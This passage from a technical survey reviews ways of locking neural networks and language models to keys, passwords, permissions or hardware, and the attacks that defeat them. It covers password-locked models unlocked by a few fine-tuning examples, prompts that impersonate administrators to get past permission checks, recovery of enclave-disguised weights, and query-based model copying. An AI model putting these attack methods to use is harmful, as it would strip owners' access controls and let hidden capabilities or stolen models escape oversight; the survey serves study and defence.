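A thief with the weights can repeat the owner's second step by freezing the whole network and searching for any mask and offset that make it classify labelled pictures correctly. These serve as a substitute key, so the thief doesn't need the real one, which these attacks did not reveal. Using 10% of the training data, the researchers found a substitute key that gave 70.9% accuracy on VGG13. On ResNet50, a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, 2% of the training data (1,000 pictures) gave 66.5%, against 74.5% with the real key. More data helped little after that.

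The evidence on fine-tuning is more limited. The researchers fine-tuned locked CIFAR-10 classifiers on other datasets, such as traffic signs, and measured their accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the key. Fine-tuning on STL-10, whose pictures are similar to CIFAR-10's, raised accuracy the most, from 21.7% to 48.7% for a locked ResNet18. An attacker who wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier would fine-tune on CIFAR-10 pictures, but the paper reports no such test on the whole network.

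### Key absorption

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, puts the key into the activations directly. The owner keeps a secret list of *m* vectors, *b*₁ to *b*ₘ, each with *d* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *d*. Each time the network runs, the program draws random coefficients and computes a fresh key,

*k* = α₁*b*₁ + α₂*b*₂ + … + αₘ*b*ₘ.

Each run uses a different key, but every valid key lies in the small subspace spanned by the secret vectors. A random vector lies almost entirely outside it. On average, (*d* − *m*)/*d* of its squared length is outside, which is 99.2% when *m* is 8 and *d* is 1,000. The program either adds the key *k* to a layer's activations *h*, giving *h* + γ*k*, or uses it to rescale them, giving *h* × (1 + γ tanh *k*), where γ sets the strength.

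Yan first trained networks with valid keys only and expected wrong keys to disrupt them, but wrong keys often had no such effect. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and its last row shows a remedy Yan tried later.

| Task and training | No key | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), key rescales | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, key added | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.7 |
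| CIFAR-10, key rescales | 81.8 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, key rescales, with a "reject" class | 0.0 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

Yan calls this failure key absorption. During training, the later layers become insensitive to the key. Suppose the score for the right class leads the score for a rival class by *M*. Adding a key *k* changes this lead by about γ(*u*·*k*), where the vector *u* describes how strongly the later layers pass the key on to the two scores. If a wrong key is random Gaussian noise, the chance that it reverses the lead is Φ(−*M*/(γσ)), where σ is the length of *u* and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *M* equals γσ, that chance is about 16%. If training shrinks σ to a third of its size, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Training on valid keys alone does not favor a large σ, because the key only interferes with classification.

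Yan's evidence for absorption is that the three accuracies converge, as they do for the digits. The second row of the table shows a different failure, in which a wrong key substantially lowers accuracy but an unauthorized user can leave the key out and get the same accuracy as a customer.

The remedy is to train on unauthorized runs as well, and Yan compared several ways of doing this. Pushing the wrong-key outputs towards uniform guessing lowered accuracy with the right key to 79.2%, while accuracy with a wrong key was still 64.4%. Yan got the clean separation in the last row by adding an eleventh class, "reject", and training the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. This separation depends on the small subspace. When Yan drew valid and invalid keys from the same random distribution, the network scored 89.5% with valid keys and 89.4% with invalid ones, because it had no pattern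 to learn.

The method also works on text. Yan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word as the number of equally likely options it would be choosing among. GPT-2's perplexity was 14.8 with the right key and about 38,000 with a wrong one, which is not far from guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 word fragments it can produce.

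An attacker who has the weights can remove the reject class. Yan's attacker deletes this class, the eleventh output of a digit classifier, and fine-tunes the rest on labelled digits, without knowing the secret vectors or which layers take the key. Fine-tuning on fifty digits, about five of each kind, restored accuracy to 97.9%, while a new network trained on the same fifty reached 64.8%. Retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network.

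An even easier attack, with no training, may be possible. Yan notes that a network can satisfy the reject training by raising the eleventh score far above the others, without changing the order of the other ten. An attacker might then ignore the top answer and use the second. How well this would work is unknown, because Yan's reported fine-tuning attacks start at fifty labelled images.

### A secret prompt for a text classifier

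Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, combined a secret with the domain locks of non-transferable learning. Their classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The texts come from five genres, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. The owner permits one genre and blocks another. Adding a secret sentence before the text lifts the block.

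Zeng and Lu train the classifier on labelled text from the permitted genre and do not need correct labels for the blocked genre. They use the maximum mean discrepancy and an auxiliary classifier to push the features of blocked text away from those of permitted text. Another loss term pulls the features of blocked text that contains the secret sentence back towards those of permitted text, so the main classifier applies what it learned from the permitted genre to that text.

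Averaged over pairs of genres, accuracy was 77.5% on the permitted genre and 36.0% on the blocked one, where guessing gives 33.3%. Adding the secret sentence raised accuracy on the blocked genre to 69.7%, but authorized users who also added it to permitted text lost about five points of accuracy there. Zeng and Lu avoided this loss with a different kind of key, a small module of 99,000 parameters that adjusts the text's numerical representation before the main network processes it. The module raised accuracy on the blocked genre to 74.4% without lowering it on the permitted one. In their main experiments, they measured performance with and without the key but did not try to unlock the classifier without the key.

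### Password-locked language models

Greenblatt and colleagues applied the idea to models that write long answers. Their locking procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset with two halves. Write *x* for a problem, *y* for an answer and *pwd* for the password. The dataset is

{(*x*, *y*) : *y* from a weak model} ∪ {(*pwd* + *x* + *pwd*, *y*) : *y* from a strong model}.

The default password was a sentence, placed before and after the problem, that described the problem as special and in need of care. In the weak half, 80% of the problems had a decoy instead, such as "Password: 1234" or the opening moves of a chess game. The decoys teach the model to respond to the right password rather than to any unusual text around the problem.

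| Task | Problems | Model to be locked | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Explaining the error in a faulty program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion |

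For the first three tasks, the researchers trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model to do the task well and used its answers as the strong answers. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the correct answers. They also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that its answers were real attempts at the problem, though usually bad ones.

### Unlocking without the password

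Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked the models by fine-tuning them on problems that lacked the password, paired with good answers, and repeating the same few examples many times. For code and mathematics, the good answers came from GPT-4. A single example often restored most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a written answer is harder to memorize and carries more information than a choice between options, which conveys at most two bits when there are four options.

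Unlocking one part of a model tends to unlock the rest. Training on 512 good answers from a single branch of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, fully restored performance on the others. A model locked on both code and mathematics recovered on both after training on one. Recovery on the multiple-choice questions varied more by subject but was still good. Giving each subject its own password did not prevent this, so an owner who sells access to subjects separately cannot rely on the passwords to keep a customer who has the weights out of the other subjects.

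In another experiment, the researchers left one subject out of the locking data, but the lock spread to that subject and the model answered badly on it too. Good answers from that subject were no more effective than usual at unlocking the model.

Training on example answers unlocked less of the models' ability when the answers were worse. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, performed better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password. On the error-explaining task, even good reference explanations left a gap, which closed when the researchers used answers from the strong model itself. This suggests that the locked model could not easily imitate the style of the references.

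An attacker who has no good answers to train on may still be able to tell good answers from bad, for example by running programs against tests. The attacker can then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favour those of its own answers that score well. In the simplest version, the researchers had the locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and error explanations. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

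An owner could exploit this by making the model's answers useless without the password. When the researchers locked a model to produce random words without the password, reinforcement learning could not unlock it. Training on good demonstrations still unlocked it, with only slightly more examples than usual. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain good answers, which are easy to find for school mathematics but may be very scarce for an ability that few people have.

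### Models that check permissions

An organization may want several levels of access instead of one password. SudoLM, published in 2025, trains a language model to control access to particular knowledge stored in its weights. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say it works through permission labels in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a user's text. They tested it on WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, treating each subject as a permission.

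In tests from a rival method's paper, SudoLM blocked public users more reliably than it blocked permission holders from subjects they weren't cleared for. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 3.7% of requests with only a public label succeeded, compared with 100% of requests with a label for the wrong subject. On two larger models, requests with the wrong label succeeded 79% and 98.5% of the time. Because these figures come from a rival's paper, they may not show SudoLM at its best. On Llama 3.1 8B, SudoLM's accuracy for authorized users was 24.4%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, while the original model scored 48%.

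Li and colleagues train the model to write out a permission check before it answers. The model states which permission the question requires, which permissions the user has and whether they match, and then answers or refuses. On Llama 3.1 8B, authorized accuracy on WMDP was 67.8%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, but on MMLU it fell from 69.5% to 62.9%. The written check controls whether the model answers, since inserting a false "mismatch" for an authorized user raised refusals from 0% to 100%. Attacks that reworded the request or appealed to authority rarely got past the check. Their highest success rate was about 9%, for public users on the smallest model.

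Two other methods change the activations rather than the weights. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) record the average activations for each permission class. When a query's activations stray from the average for the user's class, their program pushes them back towards that average and away from the classes the user lacks, or refuses the query if they have strayed too far. Prompts that impersonated another role succeeded 8–10% of the time, compared with about 30% when the rules were only in the system prompt.

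Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that permissions change a model's activations mainly within a small subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. Their method learns a small correction for each permission and applies it only within such a subspace. They tested it on questions about medical records, where the model had to leave out fields the user may not see. On Llama 3.1 8B, restricted information leaked into 9% of answers when the rules were in the prompt and into none with the correction. Under attacks that told the model to act as an administrator, the rate was 1%.

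All three 2026 papers tested their methods only with hostile prompts, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot alter the model. That setting suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but the methods give little protection to a stolen model. Li and colleagues' permission labels are not secret, so a thief can grant every permission in the system prompt. The other two methods leave the original model in the file, so a thief can run it without the corrections. Sun and colleagues present their method as a supplement to existing access controls and offer no formal guarantee.

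### Why so little training is enough

An input key cannot bring out an ability that the weights lack, so a model locked this way still contains the ability. The difficulty of unlocking it without the key depends partly on what the network computes when the key is missing. The network might do the useful computation only when the key is present, and an attacker would then have to rebuild much of it for inputs without the key. Or it might do most of the computation on every input and discard the result near the end, and fine-tuning would then only have to stop it from discarding the result.

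An attacker who retrained only the last layer of Yan's digit classifier, using fifty examples and no key, reached 97.9% accuracy. The earlier layers must therefore have still separated the ten digits while the locked network rejected them all. But digits are easy to classify, and other locks change more of the network. The AuthNet researchers added a new layer to the end of a locked ResNet18 and trained it on 20% of CIFAR-10, and accuracy reached only 16.0%. Training on random labels, which changed many layers, seems to have removed the useful information from the network's output when the key is missing. The substitute keys show that the frozen weights could still classify the images, but an attacker had to change the input to make them do so.

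For language models, the best argument that the skill comes from the weights is that the examples contain so little, since one worked solution cannot teach a model to program. The transfer between subjects also supports this, as does a variant in which Greenblatt and colleagues used the form of the problem as the password. The model learned to give strong answers to mathematics problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with a different notation. A few good examples made it solve the Spanish problems, although its locking data had contained no good answers in that form. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised accuracy. Bad answers can hardly have taught the skill, but they may have disturbed the lock. None of these attacks involves searching for the password, so making it impossible to find would not stop them.

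These are inferences from behaviour, as the researchers did not trace the computation inside the locked models. Their main experiments also favour easy unlocking, because the researchers added each lock by fine-tuning a model that already had the ability. To test whether this mattered, they trained small networks of 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. They locked some after ordinary training and trained others on the locking data from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

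Greenblatt and colleagues also caution that they trained each strong model specifically for its task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. An ability that a model had picked up only incidentally might take more examples to bring out. They also did not try to harden the locks against fine-tuning, whereas SOPHON does this for image classifiers by simulating the attack during training. Their results show how little effort an attacker needs to remove a plain password lock, but not how much more a hardened one would require.

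## Keys applied to the weights or the hardware

A password-locked model still contains a complete network that can compute good answers, and training it on a few examples can make it give those answers without the password. An owner can instead withhold part of what the network needs to run, so the weights file works only for someone who can restore the missing part, or only on a chip that restores it.

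### Encrypting every weight

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted every weight of a trained classifier. From one master key, their program derives a separate key *kᵢ* for each weight *wᵢ*. It writes the weight in binary, flips the bits at the positions where *kᵢ* has a 1 (an operation written ⊕), and looks up the result in a substitution table from AES, a standard cipher:

*wᵢ*′ = Sbox[*wᵢ* ⊕ *kᵢ*].

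Anyone with the master key can reverse both steps. The researchers locked three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million weights. The right key fully restored their accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, the classifiers did no better than guessing on average.

The substitution table is public, so only the derived keys keep the weights secret. An attacker who knew the true value of one weight could work out its derived key, and the secrecy of the other weights would then depend on how hard the derivation makes it to work out their keys from that one.

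Alam and Mukhopadhyay also fine-tuned the locked classifiers on 10% of the training data, and accuracy never rose above chance. The same attack had reached 82.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 78.5% on CIFAR-10 against HPNN, an earlier lock that uses key bits to flip the signs of values inside the network. For CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training data is 5,000 labelled pictures, which is enough to train a new classifier to well above the 10% accuracy expected by chance. An attacker with that much data would do better to train from scratch, which is good for the owner because the encrypted weights give the attacker no head start.

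Encryption stops anyone who lacks the key, but not a customer who has it. Deep-Lock decrypts the weights for every query so that the unlocked model does not stay in memory, where a thief could copy it. But a customer with the master key can run the decryption once and save the decrypted model to fine-tune, copy or sell.

One careless or dishonest customer can defeat the lock for everyone. If all customers receive the same encrypted file, they all need the same key, so the owner can neither cancel one customer's access nor tell who leaked the key. Encrypting a separate file for each customer would show whose key had leaked, but the decrypted models would still be identical. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest keeping the key in a trusted platform module, a chip that stores secrets, and assume the attacker cannot read the key there. The customer can then use the key without seeing it, but the decrypted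 weights still have to reach the processor that does the arithmetic.

### Holding back the most influential weights

Protected hardware is usually small and slow, which is a reason to protect only part of a model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a lock called ADALOC, which selects the roughly 5% of a network's neurons or image filters whose weights have the largest total size. It sets these weights to zero in the distributed file and keeps their true values as the key. Without the key, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fell from 81.4% to 1.2%.

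ADALOC's main purpose is to let an owner update a locked model. The owner freezes the public 95% of the weights and trains only the key, so each update is a new key and the public file never changes. Wang and colleagues compared ADALOC with three earlier locks, which also keep some true weight values secret. They locked a classifier trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to new tasks. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

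| Lock | CIFAR-10, with key | CIFAR-10, without key | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.3 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| NNSplitter | 94.3 | 93.4 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| CoreLocker | 94.3 | 80.1 | 87.4 | 76.3 |
| ADALOC | 91.3 | 10.0 | 88.9 | 1.0 |

With the three older locks, the update trained the network to work around the missing values. An attacker with enough data could do this deliberately, and could also train the public weights that ADALOC keeps frozen. When Wang and colleagues tried such an attack with up to 20% of the data, accuracy reached at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are too low to be a fair measure of the threat. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 labelled images, and an attacker who ignored the stolen weights and trained even a simple classifier from scratch on that many would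 score far above 28.3%.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain the collapse in accuracy. If the lock removes a fraction α of the weights in each of *L* layers, the main term in an upper bound on how much the outputs vary shrinks to at most (1 − α)ᴸ of its original size. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, that factor is about 0.54, a reduction that would not by itself make a classifier useless. The proof also assumes the weights are independent random numbers, which trained weights are not. The measured accuracies are better evidence for the collapse than the theorem.

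### What protected hardware can hide

ADALOC keeps its key in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor that hides its code and data from the machine's owner and the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Wang and colleagues say that programs in an enclave typically have about 10 megabytes of secure memory. By comparison, 5% of the weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters would take up 700 megabytes at two bytes each.

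Many designs therefore leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which the machine's owner can observe. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The enclave disguises a weight matrix *W* as a matrix *W*′ and gives *W*′ to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the input *X* by *W*′, and the enclave recovers *XW* from the result.

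The enclave must be able to undo the disguise with little computation. Adding a matrix *R* of random numbers would hide *W* well, but the enclave would then have to compute *XR* to subtract it, which is as much work as computing *XW* itself. Designers have therefore used simpler disguises, such as reordering or rescaling the columns of *W*, or adding a matrix that is mostly zeros or has low rank (one built from a few columns and rows).

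These disguises fail when the secret model was fine-tuned from a public one, as many proprietary models are. Reordering and rescaling do not change a column's direction, meaning the ratios between its numbers. Fine-tuning preserves enough of each direction for an attacker to match the disguised columns with those of the public model. Zhou and colleagues extended this idea to all four disguises, then fine-tuned the recovered model on a little data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, which the attacker labels by querying the protected model. This produced accurate copies of models protected by three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak that needs only the exposed weights and the public model, without queries or training data.

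Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises, which on average reduced the copy's accuracy to what an attacker could achieve without the weights. They tested these only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defence. ADALOC may have a related weakness because its image classifiers started from public ImageNet weights, which an attacker could use to fill the gaps before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues do not report testing this.

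Another shortcut fails even when the model has no public parent. Some enclaves mask the data they send to the GPU with random noise, and must know how the noise affects the answer to remove it. To save time, they prepare a few noise vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions for each query. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, point out that all the noise then lies in a small subspace, which an attacker can identify by collecting enough queries. They recovered the secret permutations of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model in about six minutes. All of these attacks use the data the enclave sends out, without breaking into the enclave itself.

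Newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell, have built-in confidential computing, so a whole model can run inside protected hardware. The owner still needs proof that a remote machine has such hardware before sending it a decryption key. In remote attestation, the machine supplies this proof as signed evidence about its hardware and software. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that applies this approach to model weights. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

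Attestation has weaknesses too. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a client verify a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A model owner who released a key over such a connection could be sending it to the attacker.

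### A chip that completes the calculation

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, move a single step of the model's calculation into the chip. Language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which contains a feed-forward module. This module multiplies its input by one matrix to get several thousand intermediate values, then multiplies those by a second matrix. LLA alters the second matrix so that it expects some of the intermediate values in a shuffled order. A small switching network on the AI accelerator, set by a secret key, does the shuffling. On any other chip, the values reach the second matrix in the wrong order. In symbols, the module computes

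*Y* = σ(*XA*) *R K B*,

where *A* and *B* are the two altered matrices, σ is the simple function between them, *R* is a rotation that anyone may know, and *K* is the secret shuffle.

Large language models tolerate a good deal of random damage, so LLA shuffles the neurons that contribute most to outliers, a few abnormally large values on which the model's performance depends heavily. But if only a few neurons matter, an attacker can try every order for those few and ignore the rest. The rotation *R* prevents this by spreading the influence of those neurons evenly over all the shuffled values.

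The researchers tested LLA on four models with about 4 or 8 billion parameters. Every locked configuration was unusable with a wrong key. A key of 7,168 bits, enough to shuffle 2,048 values in groups of 16, added less than 0.1% to the computation. They then attacked the locks, assuming that the attacker could query a working copy and adjust a guessed key to match its outputs. The attack put at most 86% of the neurons back in place when the key covered 256 of them, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. Each run was limited to two hours on one workstation, which is little computing time for an attempt to steal a commercial model.

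An attacker could avoid having to find the key by leaving out the shuffle, which only changes the order in which *B* receives its inputs, and retraining *B*. Li and colleagues argue that training with a wrong key can cost more than training from scratch, but they report no experiment on this. They concede that someone with enough computing power could replace the entire protected block through distillation, which trains a replacement on a working model's outputs. In the smallest model they tested, the feed-forward module has about 57 million weights, or 1.4% of the total, and the rest of the model is in the file unaltered.

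LLA protects against leaked keys better than Deep-Lock because customers receive a chip and never see the key. However, the owner changes the weights to fit the key, so every chip that runs the same file must apply the same shuffle. Anyone who read the key from one chip could publish it, and the file would then run anywhere.

### Adding refusals to a complete model

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and wants to sell abilities such as mathematics separately. For each ability, the company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests of that kind. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every ability the customer has not paid for, so the system needs no secret key or password that customers could share.

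Adding several adapters at first made the model refuse almost everything, because their effects reinforced one another. He and colleagues limit the combined adapter's strength in each layer to a fraction of the strongest single adapter's. With this limit, in tests with four abilities, the models refused every ordinary request for a locked ability and lost at most 7% of their performance on the others. Prompts designed to get round the refusals succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the strongest attack on password-locked versions that the researchers had trained to refuse succeeded between 68% and 97% of the time. The researchers counted any answer without a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success, so these figures measure whether the model refused, not whether its answer was correct.

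Locket's adapters remove abilities from its base model, whereas the secret values in ADALOC and the shuffle in LLA supply something the model file lacks. Someone who stole Locket's base model would therefore have every ability without unlocking anything. Locket (He et al.) excludes this case by assuming that customers have only black-box access.

### One file with a public and a private model

El Feghali and colleagues designed tiered language models for owners who want to publish their weights and so can't rely on a server or a special chip. The published file works as an ordinary public model, and a secret rearrangement of the same weights gives a more capable private one.

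The key is a list of swaps between units of the same kind in different layers. A unit is either a single neuron, with its incoming and outgoing weights, or an attention head, a component that lets the model draw on earlier words. The swaps move about 5% of the model's parameters, which the researchers call the tier parameters, without changing their values.

An owner cannot add such a key to a finished model, because they have to train both arrangements of the parameters together from the start. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

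Call the tier parameters *S* and all the others *R*. Let ℓ_pub be the model's loss at predicting the next word with the weights in their published order, and ℓ_key its loss after the swaps. Both losses come from the same public English text. Training adjusts the two groups of parameters by different rules:

- *S* follows the gradient of ℓ_key only.
- *R* follows the average of the gradients of ℓ_pub and ℓ_key.

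The public model still contains the tier parameters, in their published positions, but training never adjusts them to improve the public model. Only changes to *R* can improve it, so it learns to depend less on *S*. The owner can then change *S* with less damage to the public model.

In the second stage, the owner teaches the private model its extra abilities. Training freezes *R*, applies the swaps and adjusts *S* on private data. Because the public model contains the same tier parameters, the loss includes a penalty for changing its behaviour:

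*L* = (average ℓ_key on private data) + β × (average KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*) on public text).

Here *p*₀ is the public model's prediction for the next word before this stage and *p* is its current prediction. The KL divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical. The researchers set β to 0.1. A larger β protects the public model better but restricts the private model's learning more.

### What the private model learned

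El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters and tested three kinds of private ability. First, they trained the larger model's private arrangement on 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of Spanish text. Its loss on Spanish fell steadily while its loss on English stayed level. The public model did not improve at Spanish. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the public model repeated fragments of the prompt. The private model completed the sentence in grammatical Spanish with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid", but did not name the capital.

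Next, they trained the larger model to follow instructions. The private model's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps. The public model's win rate was about 15%, which the researchers consider normal for a model without instruction training.

In the third test, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the smaller model's private arrangement on their biographies. Given three facts about a person, the private arrangement always supplied the fourth correctly, while the public one never did.

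The method also works with several levels of access. In a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, the first key unlocked German, the first two together added Turkish, and all three added Spanish. The public model's loss on English changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

### Costs and key sizes

Running both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for the first training stage. Running the private one only every twentieth step reduced the extra compute to about 5%, and the private model learned Spanish almost as well afterwards. A tiered model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss on English.

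The keys are small because they record positions rather than weights. The table compares them with an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model, which learned Spanish about as well at the 180-million-parameter scale. The key sizes are theoretical minimums that assume perfect compression. The researchers did not train the two largest models.

| Parameters | Key | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 5.9 KiB | 3 MiB |
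| 650 million | 12.7 KiB | 11 MiB |
| 100 billion | 266 KiB | 1.9 GiB |
| 200 billion | 539 KiB | 3.7 GiB |

### Whether the private model resists extraction

El Feghali and colleagues claim that tiered models, unlike password-locked ones, resist extraction by fine-tuning. To test this, they gave an attacker the weights and 200 of the 400 biographies, but no key. The attacker fine-tuned the public model on these biographies and then asked it about the other 200. The model answered none of the questions correctly, even after 100 passes over the training data.

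This does not establish the contrast with password locks. Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked general skills, such as programming, where a few examples can bring out an ability that applies to every problem. The biographies are arbitrary facts, and one invented person's salary can't be inferred from another's, so learning the first 200 biographies could help with the rest only if it also switched on the private model's memory. It did not, which is some evidence for the lock. But nobody appears to have run the same test on a password-locked model that had memorized the same biographies, and such a model might have resisted as well.

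El Feghali and colleagues ran their extraction attacks only on the biographies, so they did not test whether an attacker could extract skills. One test would be to fine-tune the public model on a little Spanish, or on a few good answers to instructions, and see whether it learns faster than a tiered model that never had the private training.

Another result from the same experiment is better evidence that the lock works. The attacker's model already contained all 400 biographies in its tier parameters, yet it learned the 200 in the training set at about the same rate as two models that had never seen them. If the public arrangement could easily access the stored facts, the model should have relearned them faster. But all three models learned the set within a few passes, so the test could have missed a small advantage.

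The lock may also hold because, in the published file, the units that store private knowledge are in the wrong layers and receive inputs they did not learn to use. Fine-tuning may therefore have to rebuild the private ability, whereas in a password-locked model it often only has to bring out an ability the network already has.

### Searching for the key

An attacker could also try to work out the swaps, but a 12.7 KiB key has roughly 2^104,000 possible values, and knowing even 90% of the correct swaps is almost useless.

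A large number of possible arrangements is weak protection if the weights contain clues to the correct one. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle that required restoring the shuffled layers of a trained network to their original order. There were about 10¹²² possible arrangements, but matching layers produced a recognizable pattern when multiplied together. Park used this pattern to pair the layers, made a rough guess at the order of the pairs, and improved it step by step until the network's error was zero. The method does not carry over directly to schemes that shuffle thousands of small units, because Park had the training data and the puzzle involved only 96 whole layers.

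An attacker can use differences in weight size to identify a tiered model's keyed units with an F1 score of about 54%. These differences are mainly in the neurons, which tend to have smaller weights if the key moves them. The test favoured the attacker, who knew how many units the key involved and how the weights were grouped. In the model with three keys, the best score fell to about 41% when the attack combined neurons and attention heads.

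The attacker would still have to work out where those units go, but would not need the full list of swaps. The order of neurons within a layer does not affect a network's output, provided that each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so the attacker only has to return each neuron to the right layer. In a model with 20 layers, each neuron then has 20 possible destinations instead of many thousands of positions. There are still far too many combinations to try blindly, but an attacker could look for signs of which layer a neuron fits best.

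The attacker could also track progress by the loss on ordinary English text, a more sensitive measure than correct answers about biographies. The private model is good at English too, so a nearly correct key might show up as a lower loss. This would help most near the end of the search, because the public arrangement the attacker starts from already handles English well, and the first correct swaps might raise the loss.

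The researchers did not test attacks of this kind. They list structured searches for the key and analysis of activations among the threats they left open, and say their results do not prove security. They tried three attacks on small models and note that larger models might leak in new ways. Anyone can download McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, a smaller tiered model, and try attacks on it.

The owner must also keep the key from leaking. With a tiered model, everyone already has the weights, and a key for even a very large model would fit in an email attachment. Each published file has one key for each level of access, so the owner cannot tell from a leaked key which customer leaked it. The owner can publish a new model with a new key, but cannot lock the copies people have already downloaded.

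## Giving worse answers to people copying a model

Customers can't edit the weights of a model that stays on its owner's server, but anyone who collects enough of its answers can train a copy, which limits what any lock can protect. Some owners therefore give deliberately worse answers to queries that look like attempts at copying. In this kind of lock, an input is unauthorized because of its purpose, which the owner has to guess from the query.

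### How query extraction works

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier of dog breeds. A copier who wants a duplicate goes through four steps:

1. Choose inputs. Photographs of dogs are best, but photographs of cats will do.
2. Collect answers. The copier sends each picture to the service and saves the probability it returns for each breed. A cat that the model rates 40% terrier and 30% spaniel still reveals something about how the model tells terriers from spaniels.
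3. Train a copy, using the saved probabilities as the correct answers.
4. Test the copy on photographs of dogs.

The test can measure accuracy, the share of pictures the copy labels correctly, or agreement, the share to which the copy and the original give the same label, right or wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate can agree on as few as 80% of the pictures, if they never err on the same one, or on all of them, if they make identical errors. Someone who plans to sell a rival service needs the copy to be accurate, while someone who wants to use it to find pictures that fool the original needs the two to agree.

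Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, report that earlier attacks of this kind had produced copies with up to 99% of the original's accuracy. They tested their defence against two attacks. The first, KnockoffNets, sends the victim model 50,000 pictures from an unrelated collection. The second starts with 150 real examples, trains a copy on them, and alters each example slightly in the direction that raises the copy's loss. The victim model labels the altered examples, which doubles the collection each round, so the attacker has 9,600 examples after six rounds. The second attack produced less accurate copies.

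### Adaptive misinformation

Both attacks send many inputs unlike the victim's training data, and a classifier is usually less confident about such inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi detect them by comparing the highest probability in the model's answer, *c*, with a threshold, *t*. To make the detector more sensitive, they also train the model to spread its probabilities evenly on irrelevant pictures.

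A second network, *f̂*, supplies the wrong answers. Its training penalizes any probability it gives to the correct class. The service then returns a blend of the true answer *f*(*x*) and the false one:

*y*′ = (1 − α) *f*(*x*) + α *f̂*(*x*), with α = 1/(1 + exp(ν(*c* − *t*))).

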